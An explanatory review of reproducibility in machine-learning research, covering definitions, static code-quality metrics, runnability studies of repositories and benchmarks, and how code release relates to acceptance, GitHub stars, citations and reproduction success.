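# Code quality, reproducibility and reported performance in machine-learning papers

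## What does it mean to reproduce a result, and how is code quality measured?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples. Most research in the field is experimental. Researchers propose a method, train a model with it, measure the model on a standard test and publish the score. Reproducibility is the extent to which other people can obtain the same score. Many authors release their code with the paper, and readers often treat code that runs and looks tidy as a reason to believe the score. How strong a reason it is depends on how one defines reproducing a result and how one measures code quality, and researchers don't agree on either.

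### How a paper arrives at its number

Suppose a paper proposes a new way to classify images. The researchers pick a benchmark, which is a public dataset with a scoring rule, such as the percentage of images the model labels correctly. They train the model on one part of the data, repeatedly adjusting its internal numerical settings (its weights) to reduce its mistakes. They use another part to choose options such as the size of each adjustment, and they hold back the test data for the final score. Then they run the same test on some existing methods, called baselines. The paper's reported performance is the model's final score, say 92.0%, or its margin over the best baseline, say 1.5 percentage points.

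A model's weights begin at pseudorandom values determined by a number called the seed. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) explain in *Position* that training isn't guaranteed to reach the best possible settings from any given starting point, so a different seed can produce a different model and a different score. Careful authors average over several seeds. If a paper reports a single run and the margin is small, a reader can't tell an improvement from a lucky seed. Recording the seed helps, but the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, don't promise identical results across releases or hardware platforms.

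Papers often compare methods crudely. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, complain that in much of the literature, researchers print the best scores in bold and claim a win because "our method has more bold numbers in the table".

Artifacts are the materials released with a paper, such as code, data, trained weights and instructions. How much of a result other people can check depends on which artifacts they have. With the trained weights and the test data, someone can repeat the final scoring in minutes. Checking the training as well requires the training code, the training data and sometimes a great deal of computing time.

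### Reruns, independent reproductions and new data

In a rerun, someone tries to obtain the reported result using the authors' own code. In an independent reproduction, they work from the paper alone and write new code. A rerun usually takes much less work, but it repeats any mistakes in the code. An independent reproduction can expose a step that the paper omits or describes wrongly, but if it fails, it may be hard to tell whether the error is in the paper or in the new code. Someone can also test the method on data the authors never used, to see whether its advantage holds there.

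Reproduction studies need to define success. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and reproduced 162 of them (63.5%). He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, a claim being one checkable statement, usually a number or a comparison between numbers. For very large speed-ups he accepted anything within the same order of magnitude, so a reported 700-fold speed-up would pass at 300-fold. For comparisons with other algorithms, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. These rules are sensible but much looser than requiring the same number to one decimal place, which many people expect of a rerun.

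Researchers define "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a "bewildering range of closely related terms, often with conflicting meaning". In a 2024 paper, Raff and colleagues use "reproducibility" when a different team uses the original code and data, and "replicability" when a different team uses different code, data or both. The paper therefore classifies Raff's 2019 study as one of replicability, although its title uses the word "reproducible". Others reverse the two terms. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), a survey of definitions, quotes Drummond: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them."

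The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. In 2020 it swapped its definitions of "Results Replicated" and "Results Reproduced" to match those of other sciences (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*). "Results Reproduced" now means that another team obtained the main results using, in part, the authors' artifacts (ACM definition, reprinted in sysartifacts, *Badges*). On a 2019 paper, the badge for this is "Results Replicated".

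Researchers also use "reproducibility" to mean more than repeating experiments. Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found eight subjects. The largest, with 19.8% of the papers, was model selection, meaning how to decide which of several methods is better. Reproducibility in their own sense accounted for 16.8%. The definitions are easy to confuse. For example, "adaptability", the use of the original code on new data, is done by the original authors according to a table in the paper, but by a different team according to the text.

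A study of code and results might measure several separate outcomes. In the image example, the strength of the reported result is 92.0%, or 1.5 points over the best baseline. Its reproducibility is whether someone else gets 92.0% or close to it. Whether it supports the paper's conclusion, that the new method classifies images better, depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. If they spent months tuning their own method but ran the baseline on its default settings, a rerun would reproduce the 1.5-point gain, but the conclusion would still lack support. The same holds for data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training or selection and inflates its score. Raff and colleagues allow for such cases when they write that reproducibility may be "strictly achievable but meaningless". Conversely, a software update can make a sound result impossible to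 rerun.

### Scoring code without running it

Code quality, as researchers measure it, is a set of properties of the code itself. The easiest to collect on a large scale come from static analysis, which means examining source code without executing it. Pylint, a popular static-analysis tool for the programming language Python, checks code against a list of rules and sorts each violation into one of four kinds: errors, warnings, suggestions for restructuring ("refactor") and breaches of style ("convention"). Pylint's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the formula for the overall score:

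score = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / S)

Here E, W, R and C are the numbers of errors, warnings, refactoring suggestions and style violations, and S is the number of statements in the code. If Pylint hits a fatal problem, the score is zero. A script of 200 statements with 2 errors, 10 warnings, 5 refactoring suggestions and 25 style violations has a weighted total of 50 and scores 7.5 out of 10.

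Pylint's score can be a poor guide to whether code works. Under the same formula, another 200-statement script whose only fault is one misspelled variable name loses a quarter of a point and scores 9.75, but it crashes when it reaches that line. A script of the same length with 200 style breaches and no other faults scores zero, yet may run perfectly well.

Some researchers therefore do not rely on the total alone. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026), a study of perception software for autonomous vehicles, concentrated on the Pylint errors that stop a program from running or crash it midway. In *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance*, Mignard, Costiou and Etien (2026) studied 265,363 notebooks (documents that mix code with its output) from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. General-purpose tools miss faults specific to machine learning,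 such as random numbers that nobody can regenerate, so they added a second score to Pylint's. They calculated it with a formula of the same form, using violations of 34 rules for data-science code from another tool, SonarQube. They did not rebuild the software environment that each notebook needs, and they say that their data contain no information on whether the code runs.

The maintainability index is an attempt to put a number on how easy code is to understand and change. Several versions exist. The tool Radon uses this one, from Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*:

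MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171)

L is the number of lines of source code. G is the cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points (each "if", each loop) plus one. V, the Halstead volume, is the total count of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians. The index falls as code gets longer, denser and more branched, and rises with the share of comments, whatever their content, at least at ordinary densities. For a file of 100 lines with a volume of 1,000 and a complexity of 10, the index is about 34 with no comments and about 52 with 10% comment lines. Radon grades both files A, since any score above 19 gets an A. Radon's developers call the index "a very experimental metric" and advise against taking it as seriously as the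 other metrics they offer.

Code quality can also be assessed through documentation, such as the README, the file of instructions that visitors to a code repository normally see first. Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code, recommended a README template with six sections: introduction, requirements, pre-trained models, training, evaluation and results. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, made the site's advice official in 2020. According to Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code*, the recommendations are based on an analysis of more than 200 repositories and correlate with GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark. The template therefore partly reflects what made repositories popular, which is different from whether their code can be rerun successfully.

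Akdeniz, Tekir and Al Hinnawi (2023), in *An End-to-End System for Reproducibility Assessment of Source Code Repositories*, automated the comparison with this template. Their program splits a README into sections, and a language model scores how well each one matches each of the six headings. The README's overall score is the average of the best match for each heading, so best matches of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 0 would give 0.5. Akdeniz and colleagues tested the system on READMEs from the 100 most-starred papers of NeurIPS 2019, whose sections they had labelled by hand, and found a moderate correlation of about 0.57. The task is difficult for people too, as three annotators agreed on the label for only 731 of 1,050 sections in a separate set.

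The system's output is called a reproducibility score, where 0 means "non-reproducible" and 1 means "reproducible". The name overstates what the score measures, because the system does not examine the code or data or check whether the instructions are correct. A newer and broader assessment form, in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), has fields for whether the README explains the repository's purpose and expected outputs, the authors specify the software they used, the comments are sufficient, the code is modular, and the code includes tests. The form treats a repository that contains only a README as empty.

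### Dependencies and timed runs

Research code depends on libraries that other people write and keep changing, called its dependencies. Python authors usually list them in a file named requirements.txt or environment.yml, from which another computer can install them automatically. The list may also fix their versions, which is known as pinning. The repository behind Wolter and Veeramacheneni's own paper contains both styles, as its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *ml-swe-analysis*, shows. One file allows any version of a library called beautifulsoup4, and another requires exactly version 4.12.3. The command pip freeze writes out a complete pinned list.

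*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a repository doesn't specify which version of a library it needs. Programs used to send requests to OpenAI's language models through a Python function named `openai.ChatCompletion.create`, which OpenAI replaced with a differently named function in version 1.0.0 of its library. If a repository listed "openai" without a version number, anyone who followed its instructions after that release got the new library, and the old call failed even though the repository hadn't changed. Of the 27 repositories the paper examined, 21 used this library. Four of those made the old call without specifying a version, and two more mixed old and new calls, so no single version could run both.

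The two people testing the repositories repaired the calls differently. One rewrote them according to OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote compatibility wrappers or patched the library itself. Both got the code to run, but they were then running different programs under the same benchmark's name, and a paper that only cited the benchmark would not show either change.

Chu and colleagues found these failures through timed attempts to run the code, the most direct and most laborious kind of measurement. They tested 31 safety benchmarks for large language models. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately followed each README on a server with four powerful graphics processors and ran the example scripts. They marked code as not runnable if it still failed after four hours of setup and debugging, and where their results differed they kept the more favourable one.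 The work took more than 220 person-hours. Under these rules, 68% of the benchmarks had runnable scripts, but only 39% had scripts that ran without modification. Another 10% had scripts that did not run, and the rest offered no public code, or only data and other materials. The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that existed only on the authors' machines.

The 39% figure refers to code that is runnable in the strict sense that a stranger can execute it within a stated time by following the authors' instructions. Even such code may not reproduce the result, since an example script can finish without error and never produce the number in the paper. Static scores are also a poor substitute for trying to run the code. The three benchmarks from the second half of 2024 had the lowest average Pylint score of any half-year in the study, 4.06, and a runnability rate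 of 100%. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with what one would expect from the formula.

### What conference repositories contain

Spending four hours on every repository in the field is impractical. Wolter and Veeramacheneni instead wrote a program that gathered the GitHub links from papers accepted in 2024 at the three main conferences and checked the top level of each repository for telltale file and folder names. It found 1,008 repositories from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 898 from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and 1,568 from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

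At ICML, 95% of the repositories had a README. About half had a licence, without which GitHub's terms let others view and copy a project but not otherwise use it. Python appeared in 90.4% of the repositories, but only a combined 39.2% had a requirements.txt or environment.yml dependency file. About a quarter were packaged so that others could install them as a library. Automated tests, which check whether code does what its authors intended, were scarce at all three conferences, though slightly more common at ICLR. NeurIPS explicitly asks authors for dependency files and a licence, but its repositories were no more likely than those at the other two conferences to include dependency files, and they were the least likely to have a licence.

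The share of repositories that list their dependencies is probably higher than 39.2%, because authors can also declare them in packaging files, which the survey counted separately. But a requirements.txt file need not pin versions, so the share that would have kept working after the OpenAI update may well be lower. The program also examined the repositories as they stood in 2025, after any later cleanup or neglect. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter, Veeramacheneni and Hoyt, 2025), a revision of the same paper, widened the survey to include the journals TMLR and MLOSS.

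The shortage of tests may matter more than the missing lists. A missing library version usually causes an error message, but a bug in the code that prepares the data or computes the score can produce a wrong number without stopping the program. Wolter and Veeramacheneni advise authors to focus their tests on data preparation, because the mathematical core usually comes from large, well-tested libraries, and they warn that a bug in evaluation code can invalidate a whole project. Finding such a bug requires examining the code itself, as a later audit of NeurIPS 2025 code did, because a list of file names won't reveal it.

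## Do papers with better code report stronger results?

None of the studies covered here directly compares code quality with reported performance, so there is no effect size to quote. A direct study would take a set of machine-learning papers and compare whether the code runs, how good the documentation is or how easily the software installs with the papers' scores or their margins over baselines. Most of the studies use a substitute for performance, such as conference acceptance, reviewers' ratings, GitHub stars or citations, each of which can rise for reasons unrelated to a paper's scores.

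Mignard and colleagues' study of Kaggle notebooks relates code quality to performance, but everyone in a competition works on the same task under the same scoring rule. Researchers choose their own benchmarks and baselines for a paper, so a pattern among notebooks might not hold for papers.

A direct study would be laborious. A score of 92% on an easy benchmark may be less impressive than 40% on a hard one, so researchers would need many papers that use the same benchmark, or they would have to compare margins over baselines. But authors who neglect their baselines get bigger margins. The researchers would also have to run the code. Chu and colleagues took about seven hours per benchmark, and at that pace 300 papers would take over 2,000 hours.

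### Acceptance and reviewers' ratings

Reviewers see a paper's reported results when they decide whether to recommend it. If papers with code had much stronger results, conferences would probably accept them at a noticeably higher rate.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 submissions to four natural language processing conferences held in 2020 and 2021. The conferences required authors to fill in a checklist on what their papers reported. One item asked for a link to downloadable source code with all its dependencies specified. Authors answered yes for 45.9% of all submissions and 47.5% of accepted ones. Given the overall acceptance rate of 39.4%, these shares imply acceptance rates of roughly 41% with code and 38% without.

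The gap was probably wider at ICML in 2019. Magnusson and colleagues quote a study by Kamalika Chaudhuri and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, which found that 36% of submitted papers and 43% of accepted ones included code. These figures imply that a paper with code was about a third more likely to be accepted than one without. Neither comparison adjusts for other differences between papers, and some reviewers may reward the release of code for its own sake. A small gap at one set of conferences and a moderate one at another are weak evidence about scores, though they make a very strong link between code and results less likely.

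The checklist answers are also unreliable. Authors reported on themselves, and some answered yes because they planned to release code later. At NeurIPS 2019, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. If authors at the language conferences overstated to the same degree, the true share there would be about 33%. Some papers in the "with code" group would then have had no code, which would make any measured difference in acceptance smaller than the real one.

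Reviewers at two of the four conferences also rated each submission's reproducibility from 1 to 5. Submissions with a code link averaged 0.30 points more than those without, the largest gap for any item on the checklist. However, the reviewers were mostly guessing, because the form asked whether other researchers would be able to reproduce or verify the results but did not require reviewers to try. The gap therefore confirms that experts treat released code as a reason to trust a paper, but it doesn't establish whether they are right to do so.

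Acceptance rates also rose with the total number of yes answers on the checklist, which covers matters such as running time, data splits and the number of training runs. The count accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates (r² = 0.53). That share is high partly because it compares groups of submissions with the same count, and grouping averages away most of the differences between individual papers. The effect of a single item was slight. Submissions with a yes had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the average, and those with a no were 0.7 points below it. Submissions with a yes to every item were accepted less often than the trend predicts, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked everything without checking.

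### GitHub stars

Stars are easy to count, so several studies use them to judge which repositories are good. Papers with Code published a completeness checklist in 2020 with five items:

1. a specification of the dependencies
2. training code
3. evaluation code
4. pre-trained models
5. a README with a table of results and the exact commands that produce them

To test the checklist, the site's staff took a random quarter of the official NeurIPS 2019 repositories, marked by hand which items each one had, and kept only the Python repositories. Those with all five items had a median of 196 stars and a mean of 2,664. In the data released with the checklist, repositories with four items had a median of about 60 stars.

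Two of the 18 repositories in the top group account for the gap between 196 and 2,664 stars. One is PyTorch, the library that much of the field uses, with 36,549 stars. The other is a shared repository for many of Google's research projects, with 7,657. The remaining 16 average about 235 stars, and two of them have fewer than 30. Outside the top group, the repository for the language model XLNet had 5,114 stars even though it did not specify its dependencies.

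The median number of stars is a fairer summary, and it rises with completeness. But the checklist reflects what popular repositories had in common, so some correlation with stars is expected even in a random sample. The staff did not record the papers' scores.

Fan, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?*, examined popularity in more detail, using 1,149 repositories released with papers from five conferences between 2015 and 2018. They compared the top 20% by stars (at least 154) with the bottom 70% (at most 99). They measured each difference with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen popular repository has a higher value than a randomly chosen unpopular one, minus the probability that it has a lower value. A delta of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that every popular repository has a higher value than every unpopular one.

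The largest differences were in the README. Popular repositories had more lists (0.38), images (0.36) and blocks of example commands (0.35). For features that a repository either has or lacks, delta is the difference between two percentages. Popular repositories were 30 percentage points more likely to have a licence, 28 points more likely to mention pre-trained models, and 24 points more likely to include shell scripts, which run a series of commands automatically. They were only about 10 points more likely to provide the data. Fan and colleagues had expected copy-pasted code to put people off, but popular repositories had slightly more of it (0.13), perhaps because they contained more code overall.

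It is hard to tell whether the repositories had these features before they gained stars. Fan and colleagues downloaded all the repositories in April 2019, months or years after most of the papers appeared, and authors whose work attracts attention have good reason to improve the README. When Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell popular repositories from unpopular ones, the most useful features were images, a licence and the number of links to other GitHub repositories. Some of those links lead to other people's implementations of the same paper, which exist only because the paper had already attracted interest. Fan and colleagues do not claim that the features cause popularity.

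Stars do not guarantee that code works, either. Zhang (2019), in *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers*, tried to install five of the most-starred repositories of 2018 and run their demonstrations. Three gave the expected results, and two of those came with a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for automatically rebuilding the software environment. The fourth failed because its dataset could not be downloaded from Google Drive, although the link worked again a few days later. The fifth, an image generator called Glow, had good documentation, but its dependencies were so complicated that Zhang could not install them in a few hours.

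Zhang concludes that good documentation, easy installation and responsive authors made these repositories popular. But Zhang did not try to install any unpopular ones, so the test cannot show that they are worse in these respects. A broader survey of 1,798 repositories in the same paper found that 30% had fewer than 30 lines of README and 44% had fewer than ten commits (recorded changes to the code). The papers' authors may not be responsible for all of this neglect, because Zhang kept every repository that could be downloaded, including any written by other people. Fan and colleagues, who started from the same public list of papers with code, checked 1,448 entries by hand and found that 299 of the repositories were not the work of the paper's authors.

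### Citations

Stars and citations tend to go together. Among papers from the same year, Fan and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.73 between them, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers care about being cited, but citation counts don't isolate strong results, because people also cite papers for a useful dataset, a new idea, a well-known author or a mistake worth correcting.

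Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, modelled the yearly citations of papers he had tried to implement for his 2019 study. Papers were cited at a higher rate if he had managed to reproduce them, and also if their authors had released code. The model explained about 31% of the variation. Raff had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest, so the sample is not representative of the field.

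The same paper shows that a result about citations can easily change with the method. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy had concluded that in psychology, economics and other social sciences, papers that failed to replicate received more citations than those that succeeded. They used a Poisson model, a standard model for counts that assumes the variance equals the mean, but in their data the mean was 438 citations and the variance was 504,639. Raff reran the analysis with different models and sources of citation counts. Depending on the combination, he found either no relationship or a strong one in favour of papers that replicated. He then built a model that treats each field separately and lets the variance exceed the mean, and found no relationship in the three original fields and a positive one in medicine.

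### Which safety benchmarks researchers adopt

Chu and colleagues' study of safety benchmarks is the most detailed work on code and citations. It covers 31 benchmarks that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. These test large language models for hallucination (confident false statements) and for vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material a model processes). For comparison, they gathered 382 papers on the same topics that did not propose benchmarks.

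Chu and colleagues ran only the benchmarks' code by hand, but they collected automatic measures, including Pylint scores, for both groups. They found that 87% of the benchmark papers had accessible repositories, against 44% of the comparison group. The benchmark papers' code also tended to have higher Pylint scores (p = 0.031), but the difference was small and lost statistical significance in 8 of the 31 checks that each left out one benchmark. The two groups did not differ significantly in maintainability or complexity.

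Code ran unmodified for 12 of the 31 papers, or 39%. The paper describes this as a share of "benchmark repositories", but seven of the 31 had no code to run. Of the 24 with code, half worked as released, nine needed repairs and three did not work at all. That is still a poor result for tools meant to let other people run the same test, but it is not as bad as 39% suggests.

To measure adoption, Chu and colleagues used citation density: the average number of citations per day since release, leaving out authors' citations of their own work. They compared benchmarks according to the state of their code:

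| Comparison | Result for citation density |
|---|---|
| Runnable code, with or without repairs, against no accessible code | Higher with runnable code (p = 0.004) |
| Code that ran unmodified against no accessible code | Higher with such code (p = 0.005) |
| Code that needed modification against no accessible code | No significant difference |
| Any other pair of groups | No significant difference |

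A p-value of 0.004 means that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand if the groups did not really differ. The paper's introduction gives that figure for ready-to-use code, but in the detailed results it is for all runnable code, including code that needed repairs, and the figure for ready-to-use code is 0.005. Both significant comparisons are with papers that had no accessible code. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between code that ran at once and code that needed repairs, or between code that ran and code that didn't, though the last group had only three benchmarks, too few to make a significant result likely. The data therefore support the claim that benchmarks with working code receive more citations than benchmarks without code, but don't establish that better code brings more citations than worse code.

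Chu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between citations and Pylint score, maintainability or how actively the authors updated the repository. They conclude that researchers care whether code works, not how well it is written. That is plausible, since someone who wants to test a model has little reason to mind untidy code. But they had only 27 repositories, so they could easily have missed a modest link between tidy code and citations. At that sample size, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be significant, and higher still after their correction for testing many pairs of measures.

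The authors' fame was much more clearly associated with adoption. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. The highest h-index among a paper's authors correlated with citation density at 0.71, but did not correlate significantly with the measures of code quality. Chu and colleagues did not separate the effect of fame from that of runnable code.

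Even a perfect measure of adoption would not measure performance. The reported performance of a paper that proposes a method is how well the method does, whereas a paper that proposes a benchmark may list the scores of existing models. None of those scores is the benchmark's own, and low ones may only mean that the test is hard. Working code also helps a benchmark for a reason that does not apply to results, which is that people adopt a benchmark by running it, so a broken script directly hinders adoption. A method can be cited for a striking score that no reader ever tries to reproduce.

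### Mentions in later papers

The sentence around a citation may show whether the citing authors got the earlier work to run, which citation counts don't capture. In one example from this line of research, the citing authors "failed to reproduce their results" and used the original authors' trained model instead. If such remarks are common enough, they could substitute for reruns and take less work to collect.

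Obadage, Rajtmajer and Wu (2024), in *Can Citations Tell Us About a Paper's Reproducibility?*, tested this on 130 papers that other teams had formally tried to reproduce, most of them through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an organised effort to check published work. Each paper received a score equal to the share of its tested findings that the other team reproduced. Obadage and colleagues then collected 41,244 passages that cite these papers and trained two classifiers to label each passage positive, negative or neutral about reproducibility. They discarded scores with fewer than 50 negative passages, which left three groups of papers:

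| Share of findings reproduced | Papers | Positive passages per negative one, first classifier | Same, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Half | 12 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| All | 89 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

The ratio rises from the bottom group to the top, but three points are too few for a meaningful correlation, and Obadage and colleagues did not calculate one. The bottom group may also differ from the top one in subject. Most papers in the challenge could be reproduced, so the researchers added 16 reproduction attempts from work on recognising the structure of tables in documents, of which 11 failed. The bottom group contains 11 papers, so it probably consists entirely of these failures. Its lower ratio could then reflect how people in that specialty write about each other's work.

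The signal would be of little use for judging a single paper in any case, because even papers with no reproduced findings had at least two positive passages for every negative one. Of the 1,937 passages that the researchers labelled by hand, 158 were positive and only 23 were negative, which also gave the classifiers very little to learn from. *CC30K* (Obadage, Rajtmajer and Wu, 2025) supplies a larger training set of 30,734 labelled passages. Crowd workers labelled most of them, and the researchers added 4,905 negative ones to make up for the shortage of negative examples.

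The instructions for *CC30K* count a passage as positive if the citing authors repeated the experiments, or if they merely used the earlier paper's software to prepare data or as a comparison. A paper with convenient code can therefore collect positive passages from people who never checked its numbers. The ratio also doesn't depend on how high those numbers are, so a method with mediocre scores that everyone can reproduce would do very well on it.

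## Which features of a paper predict that its results can be reproduced?

When the people reproducing a paper can't use its authors' code, a clear explanation of the method and a full list of its settings are among the best predictors of success, and whether the authors released code matters much less. Access to the code seems to make a large difference when they can use it, although the evidence comes from small samples.

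### Working from the paper alone

Raff's is still the most detailed study of the first case. He tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162. He tested 26 features of the papers, from the number of authors to whether the paper looked intimidating, and found that ten were related to success. The table gives success rates for six of these ten and for code release, calculated from the counts in his appendix.

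| Feature | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Readings needed to implement the method | One: 45 of 45 (100%). Two or three: 70 of 78 (90%). Four or five: 33 of 57 (58%). Six or more: 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters | Specified: 138 of 192 (72%). Partly: 3 of 8 (38%). Not specified: 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Emphasis | Empirical: 66 of 80 (83%). Balanced: 65 of 91 (71%). Theoretical: 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Lines of code the method needs | Up to 500: 82 of 103 (80%). Up to 1,500: 50 of 88 (57%). More: 30 of 64 (47%) |
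| Pseudocode | Close to real code: 14 of 17 (82%). None: 58 of 79 (73%). Ordinary: 67 of 102 (66%). Terse list of steps: 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Hardware needed | Consumer graphics processor: 24 of 29 (83%). Desktop: 135 of 213 (63%). Cluster of computers: 0 of 10 |
| Authors released code (not significant) | Yes: 92 of 136 (68%). No: 70 of 119 (59%) |

Hyperparameters are the settings researchers choose themselves, such as the size of each adjustment during training. Pseudocode is an informal outline of an algorithm. Papers with terse pseudocode did worst on reproducibility, probably because readers have to look elsewhere in the paper for the details of each step.

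The strongest predictor is the number of times Raff had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole method. But failure probably raises this number, because someone who can't get a method to work keeps going back to the paper. The result for hyperparameters is better evidence, because whether a paper lists them doesn't depend on how the attempt went.

Papers with more tables and fewer equations per page were also more likely to be reproduced. But with 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two features would look significant by chance. A common, strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. After this correction, the other eight features remain significant, but tables (p = 0.010) and equations (p = 0.004) do not.

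An appendix, a simplified example problem and the venue made no significant difference to whether a paper's results could be reproduced. The difference for public data wasn't significant either, with Raff reproducing 65% of the papers that used at least one public dataset and 59% of the others. The year of publication also had no significant effect, so if there is a reproducibility crisis, it may have been going on for decades.

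Raff also emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. A reply can supply a missing detail, but Raff points out that it may also have motivated him to keep trying. He reproduced 46% of the 50 papers overall, compared with 68% of the papers he didn't ask about, presumably because he tended to write when he was stuck.

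Papers with released code were reproduced more often, but the difference of 9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Raff's main table gives p = 0.213 and his appendix gives p = 0.184; the counts produce the second figure. The 95% interval for the difference, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from −3 to +21 points, so the study can't rule out a considerable advantage for papers with code.

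Raff excluded any paper whose code he saw before he had reproduced it, which may have inflated the success rate of papers with released code. If he looked at the code mostly when an attempt was going badly, the rule removed likely failures only from that group. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, a plain-language article about the study in The Gradient, he calls released code "at best a weak indicator of reproducibility". When he presented the work at NeurIPS, about half of the people who commented had been certain that code would predict success, and the other half thought it obvious that it wouldn't.

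All of these results come from one person's attempts. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six on Bayesian methods or the four on fairness, and he warns that this may reflect his own expertise.

### How long an attempt takes

Raff's longest successful attempt to reproduce a paper took four and a half years of intermittent work. If he had given up after four years, the paper would have counted as irreproducible. To deal with this problem, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) uses survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A successful reproduction takes the place of a patient's death, so a paper that nobody can ever reproduce "lives forever".

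The method also makes use of failed attempts. If Raff worked on a paper for 200 days without success, all he knows is that it needs more than 200 days. Statisticians call such an observation censored. He used a Cox model, which has this form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard, the rate at which he succeeds at time t with papers he has not yet reproduced, and h₀(t) is a baseline that can vary over time. Each x is a feature of the paper, and each β measures how strongly that feature speeds up success. The presence of a feature with a β of 0.42 multiplies the hazard by exp(0.42), or about 1.52, at every time t.

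Raff had dates for only 90 of the 162 successful reproductions. He took them from his software library's GitHub records and his reference manager. These 90 reproductions took 218.8 days on average, with a median of 53.5. He had no times for the 93 failures, so he assigned each the mean. Using the median instead gave qualitatively similar results.

Readability again had by far the clearest effect. It multiplied the hazard by 4.46 for papers that needed one reading and by 0.27 for those that needed six or more, a 16-fold difference. Raff describes these figures as reductions and increases in reproduction time, but that is exactly right only if the hazard is constant over time. Because every failure has the same invented duration, the model's estimates also partly just reflect which papers failed.

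The multiplier for released code was 1.52, as in the example above, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 2.8 (standard error of β = 0.31, p = 0.18). The estimate again favours papers with code, but the difference could be due to chance. The interval is also approximate, because Raff had to add a penalty to the model to make it work and says that the p-values are therefore not strictly accurate.

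Raff then fitted a more flexible model based on decision trees, which was better at predicting which of two papers he would reproduce first (it ordered 80% of pairs correctly, against 73% for the earlier model). In this model, too, released code was associated with shorter reproduction times, even though he hadn't looked at the code. He suspects he may have tried harder when the existence of code gave him confidence that the method worked. Researchers who release code may also write more careful papers.

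In the flexible model, papers with at least one graph per page took slightly longer to reproduce, although graphs had made no difference to whether he eventually succeeded. Papers with up to about five equations per page were reproduced faster than papers with none, so the lesson is to use equations sparingly rather than avoid them. From about 2005 on, more recent papers also took longer, which had not shown up in the simple success rate.

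The times are calendar days, not hours of work, so they include any months Raff spent on other things. He estimates that repeating the study with 125 people would take a thousand person-years, which may be why nobody has repeated it.

### The argument that open code is not enough

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, go further and argue that conferences' emphasis on code can do harm. They start from the premise that if people can obtain a result only by running the authors' code, and not from the paper's description, the work is at best ineffective science, because nobody really understands why the method works. They then offer three reasons why released code might make this worse:

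1. Authors can leave details out of the paper because the code contains them.
2. Reviewers can run the code, see that it works and never check whether it does what the paper describes.
3. If authors withhold their code, other people have to implement the method themselves. Methods that don't work fall out of use, and authors come under pressure to correct their descriptions.

Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers and became very popular. Researchers studied it through the released code or direct translations of that code, and they say six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code doesn't follow the steps described in the paper. Raff and Farris think the field would have been better off in the long run if the code had never been released, because failed reproductions would have forced the original authors to explain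 what they had done.

The second example is Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Many people have implemented it from the paper, but neither the paper nor the code explains where its default settings come from. Later corrections to the method's details produced large improvements.

Releasing code clearly doesn't guarantee that a paper is reproducible. Raff's 2019 data include 136 papers with released code, and he failed to reproduce 44 of them when he worked from the text alone.

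The best available data give no sign that releasing code makes a paper's description worse. If authors who released code wrote noticeably worse descriptions, Raff should have reproduced their papers less often. He reproduced them slightly more often, and the interval excludes a disadvantage of more than about 3 points. This test isn't decisive, because careful authors may be more likely to release code, which could hide some harm.

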